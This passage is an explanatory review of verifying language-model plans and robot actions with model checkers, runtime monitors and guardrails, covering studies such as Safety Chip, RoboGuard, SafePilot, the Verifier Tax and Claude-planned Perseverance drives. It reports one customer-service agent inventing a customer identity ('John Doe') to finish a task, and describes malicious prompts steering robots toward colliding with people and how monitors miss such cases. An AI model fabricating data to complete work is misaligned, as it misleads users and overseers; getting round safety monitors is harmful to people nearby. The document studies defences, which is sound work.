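Even at 96% accuracy, one goal in 25 is wrong. Models make similar errors in temporal logic. Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time, but they found no study of open-ended tasks in which more than 90% of the formulas had the right meaning.

### A sound checker in a less accurate system

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, compared a language model's own verdicts on plans with those of a model checker that relied on its translations. They used problems from PlanBench, a planning benchmark from Kambhampati's group. In the direct test, GPT-4o or GPT-5 read a problem and a plan in English and judged whether the plan was valid. In the formal test, the same model saw one worked example and then translated the problem and plan for NuSMV, an established model checker:

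1. Each fact becomes a variable that is true or false.
2. The initial state sets the variables' starting values.
3. Each action becomes a rule that changes the variables if its preconditions hold.
4. A stage counter makes the actions happen in the planned order.
5. The goal becomes the formula F(goal).

NuSMV then returned the verdict. If the translation contained a syntax error, the researchers recorded the case as undecided and left it out of the accuracy figures.

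| | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with NuSMV | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with NuSMV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0% | 6.87% | 0% | 34.61% |
| Accuracy on decided cases | 99.59% | 95.89% | 80.37% | 52.06% |
| Accepted plans that were valid | 99.65% | 99.44% | 97.00% | 59.19% |
| Valid plans that were accepted | 99.65% | 93.34% | 67.99% | 45.54% |

GPT-5 with NuSMV gave the right verdict on about 89% of the plans when undecided cases are included in the total. The figures imply that, out of every 1,000 plans, GPT-5 alone would wrongly accept about two and wrongly reject about two. GPT-5 with NuSMV would wrongly accept about three, wrongly reject about 36 and leave about 69 undecided.

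GPT-4o's results are more alarming. Of the plans it accepted by itself, 3% were invalid, compared with 41% of those that passed the NuSMV model checker. This can happen even if the checker works correctly, because the model it checks may misrepresent the plan.

#### Why accuracy fell

When GPT-5 judges a plan directly, it has to get only one answer right, but a translation is correct only if every variable, precondition and effect in it is right. If a translation contains 50 of these details and each is independently right 99.9% of the time, about 5% of translations contain a mistake.

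Many of these mistakes would make a good plan fail verification. If the translation omits a fact from the initial state or spells a variable in two ways, an action's precondition may never become true. This could explain why false rejections outnumbered false acceptances by more than ten to one, although Ramani and colleagues did not analyse the causes.

A correct verdict can also come from a bad translation. Some of GPT-5's models passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. Ramani and colleagues do not say how many, because they did not systematically evaluate whether the translations kept the plans' meaning. A plan that reached the goal and then undid it would also satisfy the formula F(goal).

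#### What the formal route still offers

GPT-5's own judgement was more accurate on these problems than using a translation and a model checker. It accepted only about 0.5% of the invalid plans, whereas GPT-4 had accepted 18.55% in the earlier Blocksworld test. But a direct verdict gives a user little to inspect. A person can read, correct and rerun a translation, and when a model checker finds a violation, it can show the steps that lead to it.

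Formal verification is also more reliable when less needs translating. A delivery company, for example, can have an expert write the domain model once and check it carefully. If the planner then writes its plans in PDDL, they can be replayed without translation. Ramani and colleagues had GPT-5 build a new model for every plan, so each plan could introduce new errors.

### Voting on the translation

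One remedy is to translate a request many times and keep the most common result. In Wu, Xiong and colleagues' *SELP*, a language model explains and rephrases a command in 20 ways, and a second model writes ten temporal-logic formulas for each version. The program Spot then groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence, and the result comes from the largest group.

| Test commands | Accuracy without voting | Accuracy with voting | Share of errors removed |
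|---|---|---|---|
| Drone navigation | 88.4% | 98.0% | 83% |
| Moving blocks on a table | 87.4% | 95.2% | 62% |
| Street navigation (OSM) | 92.7% | 96.6% | 53% |
| Household navigation (CleanUp) | 91.0% | 96.0% | 56% |

Wu and colleagues argue that majority voting can provide high confidence if a model is right more than half the time. That holds if the errors are independent. With 200 independent votes, each 88.4% likely to be right, the chance of a wrong majority would be less than one in 10³⁰. In their results, the majority was wrong 2% of the time, so the errors must be strongly correlated.

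The reason is probably that some commands mislead the model almost every time. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on 98 out of 100 commands, but only 10% of the time on the other two, where it keeps making the same mistake. Its average accuracy is then 88.4%, and voting raises it to 98%, as in the drone test. For each of the two difficult commands, about 180 of the 200 votes support the same wrong formula. More votes would not correct the error, and the large majority would make it look like a confident answer.

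For the drone and table commands, the researchers also generated the formulas first and then had language models phrase them in English, so every command started with one definite meaning. This is an unusual advantage, because a real user may not have decided exactly what a request means.

SELP uses the winning formula to control the planner as it writes. If an action would make the formula impossible to satisfy, the system blocks it and the planner has to choose another. In the drone tests, this raised the share of plans that followed the command from 80.8% to 95.2%. The system enforces a wrong formula in the same way, which can prevent the planner from doing what the user asked.

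### Writing the plan and the specification separately

If one model writes both a plan and the formula that the plan must satisfy, a single misunderstanding can affect both. Zuzuárregui and Carpin's farm system tries to prevent this by keeping the two tasks apart:

1. One agent running Claude Sonnet 4 writes the robot's mission, and another writes a temporal-logic formula from the same request.
2. The system checks that both agents found the same number of tasks, but otherwise keeps their work separate.
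3. Spot generates examples of missions that the formula would allow, and GPT-5 judges whether they match the request.
4. If GPT-5 rejects the examples, the second agent rewrites the formula.
5. SPIN, another model checker, tests whether the mission satisfies the approved formula. If it doesn't, the first agent rewrites the mission.

The system can catch misunderstandings. One request, for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", could mean one reading of each tree, two readings of each, or two readings taken between them. GPT-5 rejected the first interpretation, and the agent corrected its formula.

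Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried 14 requests five times each, and the system succeeded in 63 of the 70 attempts. It detected 16 conflicts and resolved ten of them. All 20 attempts at the farmers' own requests succeeded without a conflict. One of those requests, to plant 300 feet of long beans, appears to be the order that would have sent the robot out of the field.

That case shows that separate generation does not guarantee independent errors, a problem Butler and Finelli also discuss for separately written programs. Both agents used the same model and read the same words, so they could make the same mistake. Using GPT-5 as the judge reduces the risk of errors specific to one company's model, but its task was also only to check whether the examples matched the request. Both agents and the judge could accept 300 feet because the farmer had said it.

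The system had received the field's boundaries, so it had the information needed to catch the problem. A person could write the rule "stay inside the field" once, and the system could check it for every mission. Zuzuárregui and Carpin also call for general constraints of this kind. Their formulas exclude the "always" operator but could express the rule as "inside the field until the mission ends".

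### Letting users set the rules

Another approach is to ask users whether the system has understood them. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that extracts rules from a request, translates them into temporal logic and translates the result back into English. The user ticks the rules that are right. A model checker then tests the plan against the ticked rules and reports any that the plan breaks.

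This assumes that the English version reveals mistakes in the formula. A faithful translation of F(snack_given) would be "a snack is given at some point", and the user would have to notice that "during the cooking" is missing. A language model's translation might also include the missing words because they fit the likely intent, which would hide the error.

Formulas written by experts can go wrong too. One of VeriPlan's published templates represents "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM" as:

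G (Wednesday ∧ 6:00PM) → F dinnerParty

Under the usual reading of these symbols, this means "if it is always six o'clock on Wednesday, there is a dinner party at some point". It is not always six o'clock on Wednesday, so the condition is false and the formula is true for every plan, including one with no party. Moving the brackets to cover the whole formula would still allow the party to be on Thursday.

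VeriPlan also has a slider for how strict each rule is. The checker randomly selects which rules to test and is less likely to select less strict ones, so two checks of the same plan could give different results. In a study with 12 participants, model checking improved people's ratings of the plans and of their control over them, but those ratings don't measure how many plans were valid.

In U-Define, the successor to VeriPlan, users instead mark each rule as hard or soft. A model checker tests the hard rules, and a language model rates the plan from one to five stars on how well it follows the soft ones. If someone marks a medication schedule as soft, only the language model will check it.

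The hard rules also depend on translation. Lee and colleagues report 83.12% "accuracy" for 36 translated rules, but this figure measures how closely the text of each formula resembled one written by a person. The formulas G(!door_open) and G(door_open) are about 92% similar by this measure, though the first means the door is never open and the second means it is always open. The score therefore can't be compared with the percentages of correct translations in other studies.

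The researchers also examined the errors by hand and found 13 cases in which the model used the wrong name for a fact, such as `mom_external_battery_charger` instead of `mom_takes_battery_charger`. When the plan and the rule use different names, the checker may report that a completed task wasn't done. The mismatch is more dangerous when the rule forbids something, because the checker won't find a violation if the name in the rule never appears in the plan.

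The plan also needs translating. In one cooking plan, GPT-4 recorded the step "Dice tomatoes and basil" as mixing instead of chopping. A rule about knives could then not be applied to that step, even if the user had approved a perfect translation of the rule.

### From the definition to the code

Specifications in PDDL avoid many of these problems, but someone still has to turn the definition of a valid plan into a program. The validator VAL is written in C++ and optimised for speed, which makes its code hard to check against the definition. Patrik Haslum's validator INVAL follows the definition more closely but runs much more slowly.

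Abdulaziz and Lammich found faults in both VAL and INVAL. VAL confused facts with similar names, sometimes rejected valid plans that contained an action with no preconditions, and crashed on 111 problems from planning competitions. INVAL could run forever if a domain's type definitions were circular. The confusion between facts never appeared in the competition problems, so testing on those alone would not have revealed it.

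They solved this by separating the definition from the fast program and writing the definition in Isabelle/HOL. The part that defines a valid plan takes about 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding part of VAL. They then wrote an efficient validator and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. The validator was much faster than INVAL and competitive with VAL.

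They also proved properties of the definition, such as that carrying out a well-formed plan can never produce a fact that the domain did not declare. Such a theorem can't prove that the definition is what people intended, but a mistake in the definition might be exposed by making the proof fail.

#### What a definition leaves open

In *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) extended the method to plans with durations. To write an exact definition, they had to settle questions that PDDL leaves open. Suppose a vehicle has the type "either truck or boat", and an action requires a truck. Following Abdulaziz and Lammich, they accept a vehicle only if the action allows all of its possible types, so they reject this one. Another validator could reasonably use a different rule.

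Abdulaziz and Koller also dropped the minimum time gap that VAL requires between actions that interfere with each other. Their validator uses exact fractions and accepts any gap greater than zero, so it and VAL can give different verdicts on the same plan even if neither program has a bug.

#### What remains trusted

Both verified validators rely on an unverified parser to read the PDDL files. If the parser dropped the word "not" from a precondition, the rest of the program would correctly check the plan against the wrong problem. Users of the 2018 validator also have to trust the command-line program that passes on the files and displays the result. They have to trust Isabelle too, although it reduces the risk of error by using a small core to check every proof.

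VAL's verdicts have been largely reliable in practice. The 2022 validator gave the same verdict as VAL on every test plan, and most of the differences in the 2018 competition tests were crashes. For ordinary PDDL plans, a bug in VAL is therefore much less likely to cause trouble than a mistranslated request. A verified validator is still worth using where failures would be serious, since checking a plan never took it more than a second in the 2022 tests.

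### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a similar structure for AI systems much more capable than a delivery planner. It has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

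In the delivery problem, the domain model serves as the world model, and a rule such as "never carry the food with the solvent" is a safety specification. The proposal is far more ambitious because it covers systems that could affect people and the environment in many ways. It also allows for uncertainty, so the proof might show that the probability of harm is below some limit.

The main objection is that nobody can model the world well enough. Listing where a truck can drive is easy, but no one can write down how a new drug will affect every patient or how a crowd will react to a message. Even a perfect theory would need accurate information about the current situation. A proof based on a poor model could be worse than no proof if it makes people less careful.

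Suppose such a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most ε when the model is adequate, and let m be the probability that the model is inadequate. The total probability of harm is then at most ε + m. If ε is one in a billion but m is one in 1,000, the bound on the real-world probability of harm is only about one in 1,000.

#### Modelling limits instead of details

One reply is that a model can be useful without predicting exactly what will happen. Suppose a truck is travelling at 20 metres per second, 60 metres from a junction. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is the rate at which it can slow down. If a is between 4 and 8 m/s², the truck needs between 25 and 50 metres to stop, so a verifier can prove that it will stop in time without knowing anything else about the road surface.

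The proof fails on ice, where the deceleration a might be only 1 m/s² and the truck would need 200 metres to stop. Engineers could widen the range to include ice, but the verifier would then reject the plan even on a dry road. To get a plan accepted, they would have to lower the truck's speed or measure the road surface. Using a range removes the need to predict the exact value, but engineers must still find limits that hold and keep them narrow enough for the system to be useful.

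Supporters can also restrict what the AI system does. A system that only sets the timing of traffic lights has fewer ways to cause harm than one that can send messages and spend money. Sensors can help too by detecting when conditions leave the range the model covers, as long as there is still time to respond safely.

Test results depend on assumptions about the world too. With a formal model, at least some of the assumptions are written down, where experts can challenge them. This is a good argument for writing formal models, but it doesn't show that a sufficiently accurate one exists for every task.

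The strength of the objection depends on the task. Engineers already have reliable limits for braking distances and the loads a bridge can carry, for example, so proofs about machines in controlled settings can be valuable. For an AI system that gives medical advice or negotiates with people, no one yet knows how to write limits that are both trustworthy and narrow enough to use.

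## From a verified plan to safe execution

A verifier checks a plan against a model, but a truck or a robot carries it out in the world. The seven-step delivery plan is valid, yet it can still go wrong on the road:

- An action has a different effect from the one in the model. The driver loads the red package, but it slides off the tailgate and the truck leaves without it.
- Something outside the plan changes. The police close the road to Lyon after the truck has set off.
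- A sensor is wrong. A scanner in Lille mistakes another parcel for the blue package, so the computer records in(blue, truck) while the package is still on the shelf.

In each case the recorded state no longer matches the real one, so any later check that relies on the record can give the wrong answer.

Even telling whether an action worked can be hard for a robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 13 AI systems that judged from images whether a robot had handled an object successfully. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. A system that judged each step correctly 77% of the time, independently of the other steps, would wrongly report at least one failure in 93% of ten-step plans in which every step succeeded.

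### Before, during and after a change of plan

A check before execution can cover the whole plan and reject it before anything irreversible happens. If the verifier is sound and the model describes everything that happens during execution, a plan it accepts will reach its goal without breaking a stated rule. The check needs a complete plan, so it doesn't suit an agent that chooses each action after seeing the result of the last.

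A check during execution compares the next action's preconditions with the latest observations. Unloading the red package in Lille requires it to be in the truck, so a driver who checks this first will find it missing. Checking each action's effects as well would reveal the loss in Paris, before a wasted journey. Such checks can guarantee that no action starts when an observed precondition is false. They can't correct a false observation, and Dantas and colleagues note that the checks cover only the next action or a few steps ahead.

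Replanning means looking for another plan with the observed state as the new initial state. The new plan needs its own check, which gives the same guarantee as the original check but starts from more recent information. A new plan may not exist. For example, if the only road to Lyon is closed, the blue package can't get there.

NASA's Perseverance rover replans its own work on Mars. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes its On Board Planner, which makes scheduling decisions on the spot to waste less time and energy. According to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026), the software reached the rover in late 2023 and has raised its scientific productivity by more than 10%.

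### Claude's two drives on Mars

Perseverance also made the first drives on another planet to be planned by a generative AI model. It drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, used Anthropic's model Claude to plan them, as described in JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

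Human drivers normally plan a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They can't steer the rover directly, because a signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars. The second drive lasted two and a half hours, and the rover averaged 1.6 metres a minute. At that speed, even with a continuous radio link, it would have covered about 66 metres between photographing a hazard and receiving a reply. A bad route can end a mission. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

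For these drives, the work went as follows:

1. JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover.
2. Claude studied images from orbit and data on the slope of the ground, and identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples.
3. It built a path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own waypoints and revised them. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL developed for earlier rovers.
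4. The engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables.
5. They reviewed the route and made minor changes. Images from the ground, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so the drivers divided the route more finely there.
6. They sent the commands to Mars. Between waypoints, the rover's AutoNav software steered around obstacles.

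NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows AutoNav's part in the second drive. The rover kept comparing several possible paths as it moved, and built a height map of the ground from its own data.

#### What kind of checks these were

| Check | Kind | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's criticism of its own waypoints | Heuristic | Poor choices visible in the data Claude had |
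| Digital twin | Simulation | Faulty commands, and hazards that the simulation included |
| Engineers' review | Human | Hazards visible in the ground-level images |
| AutoNav | Automatic, during the drive | Obstacles within range of the rover's sensors |

Neither NASA JPL nor Anthropic describes a formal proof that the route was safe. A program can determine exactly whether a command is well formed, but not whether a patch of Martian sand will hold a rover.

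The two organisations also describe the simulation differently. NASA JPL says it was used to ensure that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards. In either case, the 500,000 variables show how much detail the engineers checked, not how many different conditions they tried. If the simulated ground was firm where the real ground was soft, tracking more variables would not have revealed the problem.

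#### What two successes can show

With 95% confidence, two successful drives rule out only failure rates above 78%. If half of all such drives failed, two in a row would still succeed a quarter of the time.

The successes also reflect the whole process, including the engineers' changes and AutoNav, so they don't show how Claude's unedited route would have fared. The two drives covered 456 metres, about 1% of the 45 kilometres that Perseverance had driven by October 2026, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). AutoNav has a much longer record. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the rover uses it for most of its driving, while NASA was still testing AI for preparing routes.

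The drives show that a language model can produce a route that experts are willing to use after small changes. The engineers estimate that Claude will halve their route-planning time. That would be a clear gain if they spend less time drawing routes, but reviewing routes less carefully would weaken the only check known to have changed the route.

### How a runtime monitor enforces a rule

A *runtime monitor* checks a plan's actions during execution and can block them. Many monitors use rules written in temporal logic and convert each formula into an *automaton*, a small state machine that stores only the information needed to check the rule.

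Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built such a monitor for household robots. One of their rules is "you have to turn on coffee machine before picking up the book". An automaton for it needs three states:

| Current state | Machine off, book not held | Machine on | Machine off, book held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Waiting | Released | Violated |
| Released | Released | Released | Released |
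| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The automaton starts in "Waiting". Once the machine has been on, the rule has no further effect, even if someone switches the machine off again. The monitor doesn't need to store the robot's whole history, because the current state of the automaton contains everything the rule depends on.

For each action that the language model proposes, Safety Chip does the following:

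1. It predicts which facts the action will change.
2. It looks up the automaton's next state.
3. If the rule would be violated, it blocks the action. A language model then explains the violation, and the agent proposes something else.
4. Otherwise the robot carries out the action and the automaton moves to its new state.

In one example, the agent had to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules. When it tried to pick up the book too early, the monitor blocked the action, and the agent sent the robot to the coffee machine first. After shelving the book, the agent tried to stop, but the monitor blocked this too because another rule required a visit to the television next.

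Blocking forbidden actions can't guarantee that a robot follows the television rule. A robot can obey a "never" rule by standing still, but it has to move to visit the television. If its battery ran out on the way, it would break the rule even though the monitor had never allowed a forbidden action.

#### Results with and without expert checks

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. They ran one set of tests with rules about the order of visiting rooms and another with rules about handling objects:

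| Agent | Rooms: completed | Rooms: safe | Objects: completed | Objects: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The perfect safety scores follow from the design as long as its assumptions hold. Yang and colleagues assume that the monitor knows which facts are true and correctly predicts the effects of every action. In these tests, the simulator supplied the facts, so there were no sensor errors. Without expert checks, mistranslated rules let some violations through and made some tasks harder to finish.

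They then used a real Spot robot for two tasks with up to ten rules each, again assuming correct formulas and no mechanical failures. Safety Chip was safe in every run and completed 98% of the tasks. GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt also completed 98%, but only 34% of its runs were safe, and none of those with more than five rules were. In three further tests, the rules made the task impossible. Safety Chip stopped without breaking a rule, while the other agents tried to finish and broke some.

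#### Safe steps into a dead end

Xu, Liu and Kong (2026) object in *SafePilot* that checking one step at a time can lead a system to a state from which it can't reach the goal. Suppose the delivery truck has fuel for three drives, exactly as many as the plan needs. An agent that chooses its actions one by one might drive to Lyon first, which breaks no rule and satisfies every precondition. But with two drives left, the truck can't fetch the blue package from Lille and bring it to Lyon.

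Checking the complete plan would have exposed the problem before the truck left. A monitor could also catch it by searching for a route to the goal before allowing each action, but it would then have to solve a planning problem at every step.

### RoboGuard

Safety Chip enforces rules that people have written for particular objects and places. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which starts from general rules such as "do not harm humans" and derives specific rules for the robot's surroundings.

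In RoboGuard, a language model receives the general rules, a description of the robot and a map of nearby regions and objects. It doesn't receive the user's request, so a malicious user can't use the request to make it ignore the rules. The model writes temporal-logic formulas for the current situation, and a program combines them into one automaton. RoboGuard runs the whole proposed plan through the automaton. If the plan ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard discards the plan and keeps only the safety formulas as the robot's instructions.

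RoboGuard repeats the process as the map changes. In one test, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. When a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard wrote a new rule and blocked the collision.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's output always satisfies the safety formulas, whatever plan the robot's language model proposes. They do not prove that the formulas are right, so they measured how often the complete system failed. In simulation, specially designed malicious prompts produced unsafe plans 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% of the time with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the attacker could also see its internal workings. All ten harmless tasks still succeeded.

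When users simply asked for the harmful behaviour, the unprotected robot complied only 1.3% of the time, so the 92.3% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. RoboGuard's remaining failures came from missing or wrong formulas, and some tests depended on recognising that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers stopped the language model from reasoning step by step before writing the formulas, the failure rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

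On a real robot, none of 35 malicious requests succeeded. If those were independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. The theorem doesn't narrow that range, because it covers only how the formulas are enforced. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, because a plan that hits a person missing from the map can satisfy every formula.

### Safe success rate

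A robot that never moves is safe, and a robot that ignores every rule may finish all its tasks. Reporting safety and success separately can hide how often an agent achieves both. The *safe success rate* is the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without any safety violation. For n tasks, let rᵢ be 1 if the agent completes task i and 0 otherwise, and let vᵢ be 1 if it breaks a rule on the way and 0 otherwise. Then:

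safe success rate = (1/n) Σ rᵢ(1 − vᵢ)

In the room tests, Safety Chip with unchecked formulas completed 76% of tasks and was safe in 84%. It could have completed anywhere from 60% to 76% of tasks safely, depending on how many of the tasks it failed to complete were also unsafe. GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt completed every task and was safe in 56%, so it completed 56% safely. Safety Chip led by 28 percentage points in safety, but its lead in tasks completed safely could be as small as four points.

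#### Blocking 94% of unsafe actions

Dantas and colleagues report that even when a verifier stopped 94% of unsafe actions, the agents' safe success rate was below 5% in most settings. They attribute the low rate to agents finding other unsafe routes. They rate the certainty of this evidence at their lowest grade because it comes from one study.

That study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), used simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, where an agent looks up accounts and changes bookings or orders. The agents ran on two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. It compared an agent that acted directly with versions that planned each action and had a verifier review it. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, so it gave no guarantee. After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the last proposal anyway.

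The table compares the direct agent with the version whose verifier received the safety rules:

| Model and setting | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
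| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Blocking did not cause the low safe success rates, which were already close to zero without a verifier. In the airline setting, blocking even raised GLM-4-9B's rate. The agents also failed most tasks even when rule violations were not counted against them, which already limited the safe success rate to under 30%.

The 94% comes from one combination, GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, where nearly all the violations involved invented data. In one run without a verifier, a customer declined to give identifying details, and the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task.

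A verifier might not have stopped that lookup. Under the published prompt, the verifier was supposed to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity, because an agent has to search before it can confirm who the customer is. The rule that let the last proposal through after three rejections can't account for many of the violations, because only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier reached that limit. It seems more likely that the verifier missed many invented identifiers and that the 94% doesn't fully reflect them.

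Sah and colleagues instead propose a deterministic check that would reject any identifier that had not appeared earlier in the session. A short program could do this exactly, but it would also have to check that the identifier belonged to the right customer.

The researchers also emphasise that agents seldom succeeded after a rejection, but agents did only slightly better without one. Among runs with no technical error, 18.7% of those with a rejection succeeded, compared with 21.3% of those without. Most of the failures therefore reflect how weak the agents were at the tasks. The clearest drawback was the extra computation. Planning and verification together multiplied the amount of text the models processed by 2.0 to 2.8, an overhead the researchers call the "verifier tax".

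The study is good evidence that a high blocking rate doesn't imply a high safe success rate. It provides little evidence about how much a sound monitor would reduce how many tasks a capable agent completes. In the Safety Chip experiments, 98% of tasks were both safe and complete when the monitor used expert-checked formulas.

### Guarantees and measurements in physical systems

A *cyber-physical system*, such as a robot or an autopilot, combines software with physical equipment. Recent work on language models that plan for such systems includes both guarantees and measurements, which are easy to confuse.

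SafePilot, built by Xu and colleagues, uses a generate-and-verify loop like LLM-Modulo's. A language model translates the user's constraints into logical formulas, an expert reviews the formulas, and established tools check each complete plan against them. For difficult tasks, SafePilot first splits the goal into smaller goals, then revises earlier parts of the plan if a later part fails.

As with LLM-Modulo, the guarantee covers only the plans that SafePilot returns. Xu and colleagues measured how often it returned a plan on 50 Blocksworld problems with up to 13 blocks and 50 navigation problems with up to 15 cities. It solved more problems than simpler versions of the system, but its success rate in Blocksworld fell as the number of blocks grew. They also ran one verified plan on a real robot arm, which shows that the software can control an arm but gives almost no information about how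 often the arm would drop a block.

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), at the other extreme, provides measurements but no guarantee. Four general-purpose models tried to drive a real Toyota Corolla slowly around a course of cones in a car park, with up to three attempts each. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway point. The car could keep moving while a model was still processing, so even a correct decision could arrive too late.

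| System | Guaranteed, if its assumptions hold | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip | No action runs if the monitor predicts that it breaks a rule | Tasks completed; safety with unchecked formulas |
| RoboGuard | The output satisfies the generated safety formulas | How often malicious requests succeed |
| SafePilot | Every returned plan meets the reviewed formulas | How often it returns a plan |
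| Perseverance drives | No published guarantee | Two successful drives |
| DrivingBench | None | One completed course |

None of these guarantees covers both safety and task completion in the physical world. Dantas and colleagues conclude the same about the 38 studies they surveyed.

### Fallbacks

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A verified plan can support one part of it, the claim that the plan breaks no stated rule if the model is accurate. The safety case must also cover what happens when the model is wrong.

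Again, let ε be an upper bound on the probability of harm when the model is adequate, and let m be the probability that it isn't. The earlier bound of ε + m assumes that an inadequate model always leads to harm. If it does so only with probability f, the bound falls to ε + mf. Better models reduce m, while monitors and fallbacks reduce f. If the model is inadequate in one run out of 100 and the fallback prevents harm in 49 of every 50 such cases, mf is one in 5,000.

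The value of f has to reflect failures with a common cause. If the truck's computer and its monitor both rely on the same dirty camera, the monitor may miss exactly the situations where the plan goes wrong.

A *fallback* is what the system does when it can't safely continue. A rover can usually stop and wait, and a truck can pull over, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Blocking an action is not always a safe fallback, because a robot can stop exactly as its monitor requires and still obstruct an emergency exit.

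A system can keep a fallback available by checking, before each action, that it could still reach a safe state afterwards. If it starts with a safe fallback and takes only actions that preserve one, it will always have one. This guarantee requires an accurate model of the fallback, but that model can be much simpler than the model of the whole task. For example, stopping a truck requires cautious limits on braking and a clear stretch of road, but no information about the packages.

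The check has to include delays. In the earlier braking example, the truck had 60 metres to stop and needed up to 50. At 20 metres per second, a reaction time of half a second uses up the remaining 10 metres.

### Where human review helps

Human review is most useful when people have information that the planner and verifier lack. JPL engineers had ground-level images that Claude hadn't seen, and they could take their time because a parked rover is safe. Review is also efficient when one approval applies to many plans. In SafePilot, an expert approves the formulas once, and the system can reuse them for every attempt at the same task.

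Asking a person to approve each action is less reliable, especially if nearly all the actions are fine. A reviewer who sees only the word "valid" has little to assess. It would help more to show the reviewer which assumptions the verdict depends on and how recent the observations are.

People can also take over when a monitor blocks the obvious next step. In one of Sah and colleagues' runs, a customer asked for a full refund and insisted they had booked ten hours earlier, but the airline's records showed an older booking that didn't qualify. The verifier blocked the refund, and the agent transferred the customer to a human. The benchmark counted this as a success.

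An airline customer can wait safely, but a truck moving at 20 metres per second travels 200 metres in the ten seconds that a remote operator might need to understand the situation. The truck should therefore start its fallback before it requests help.
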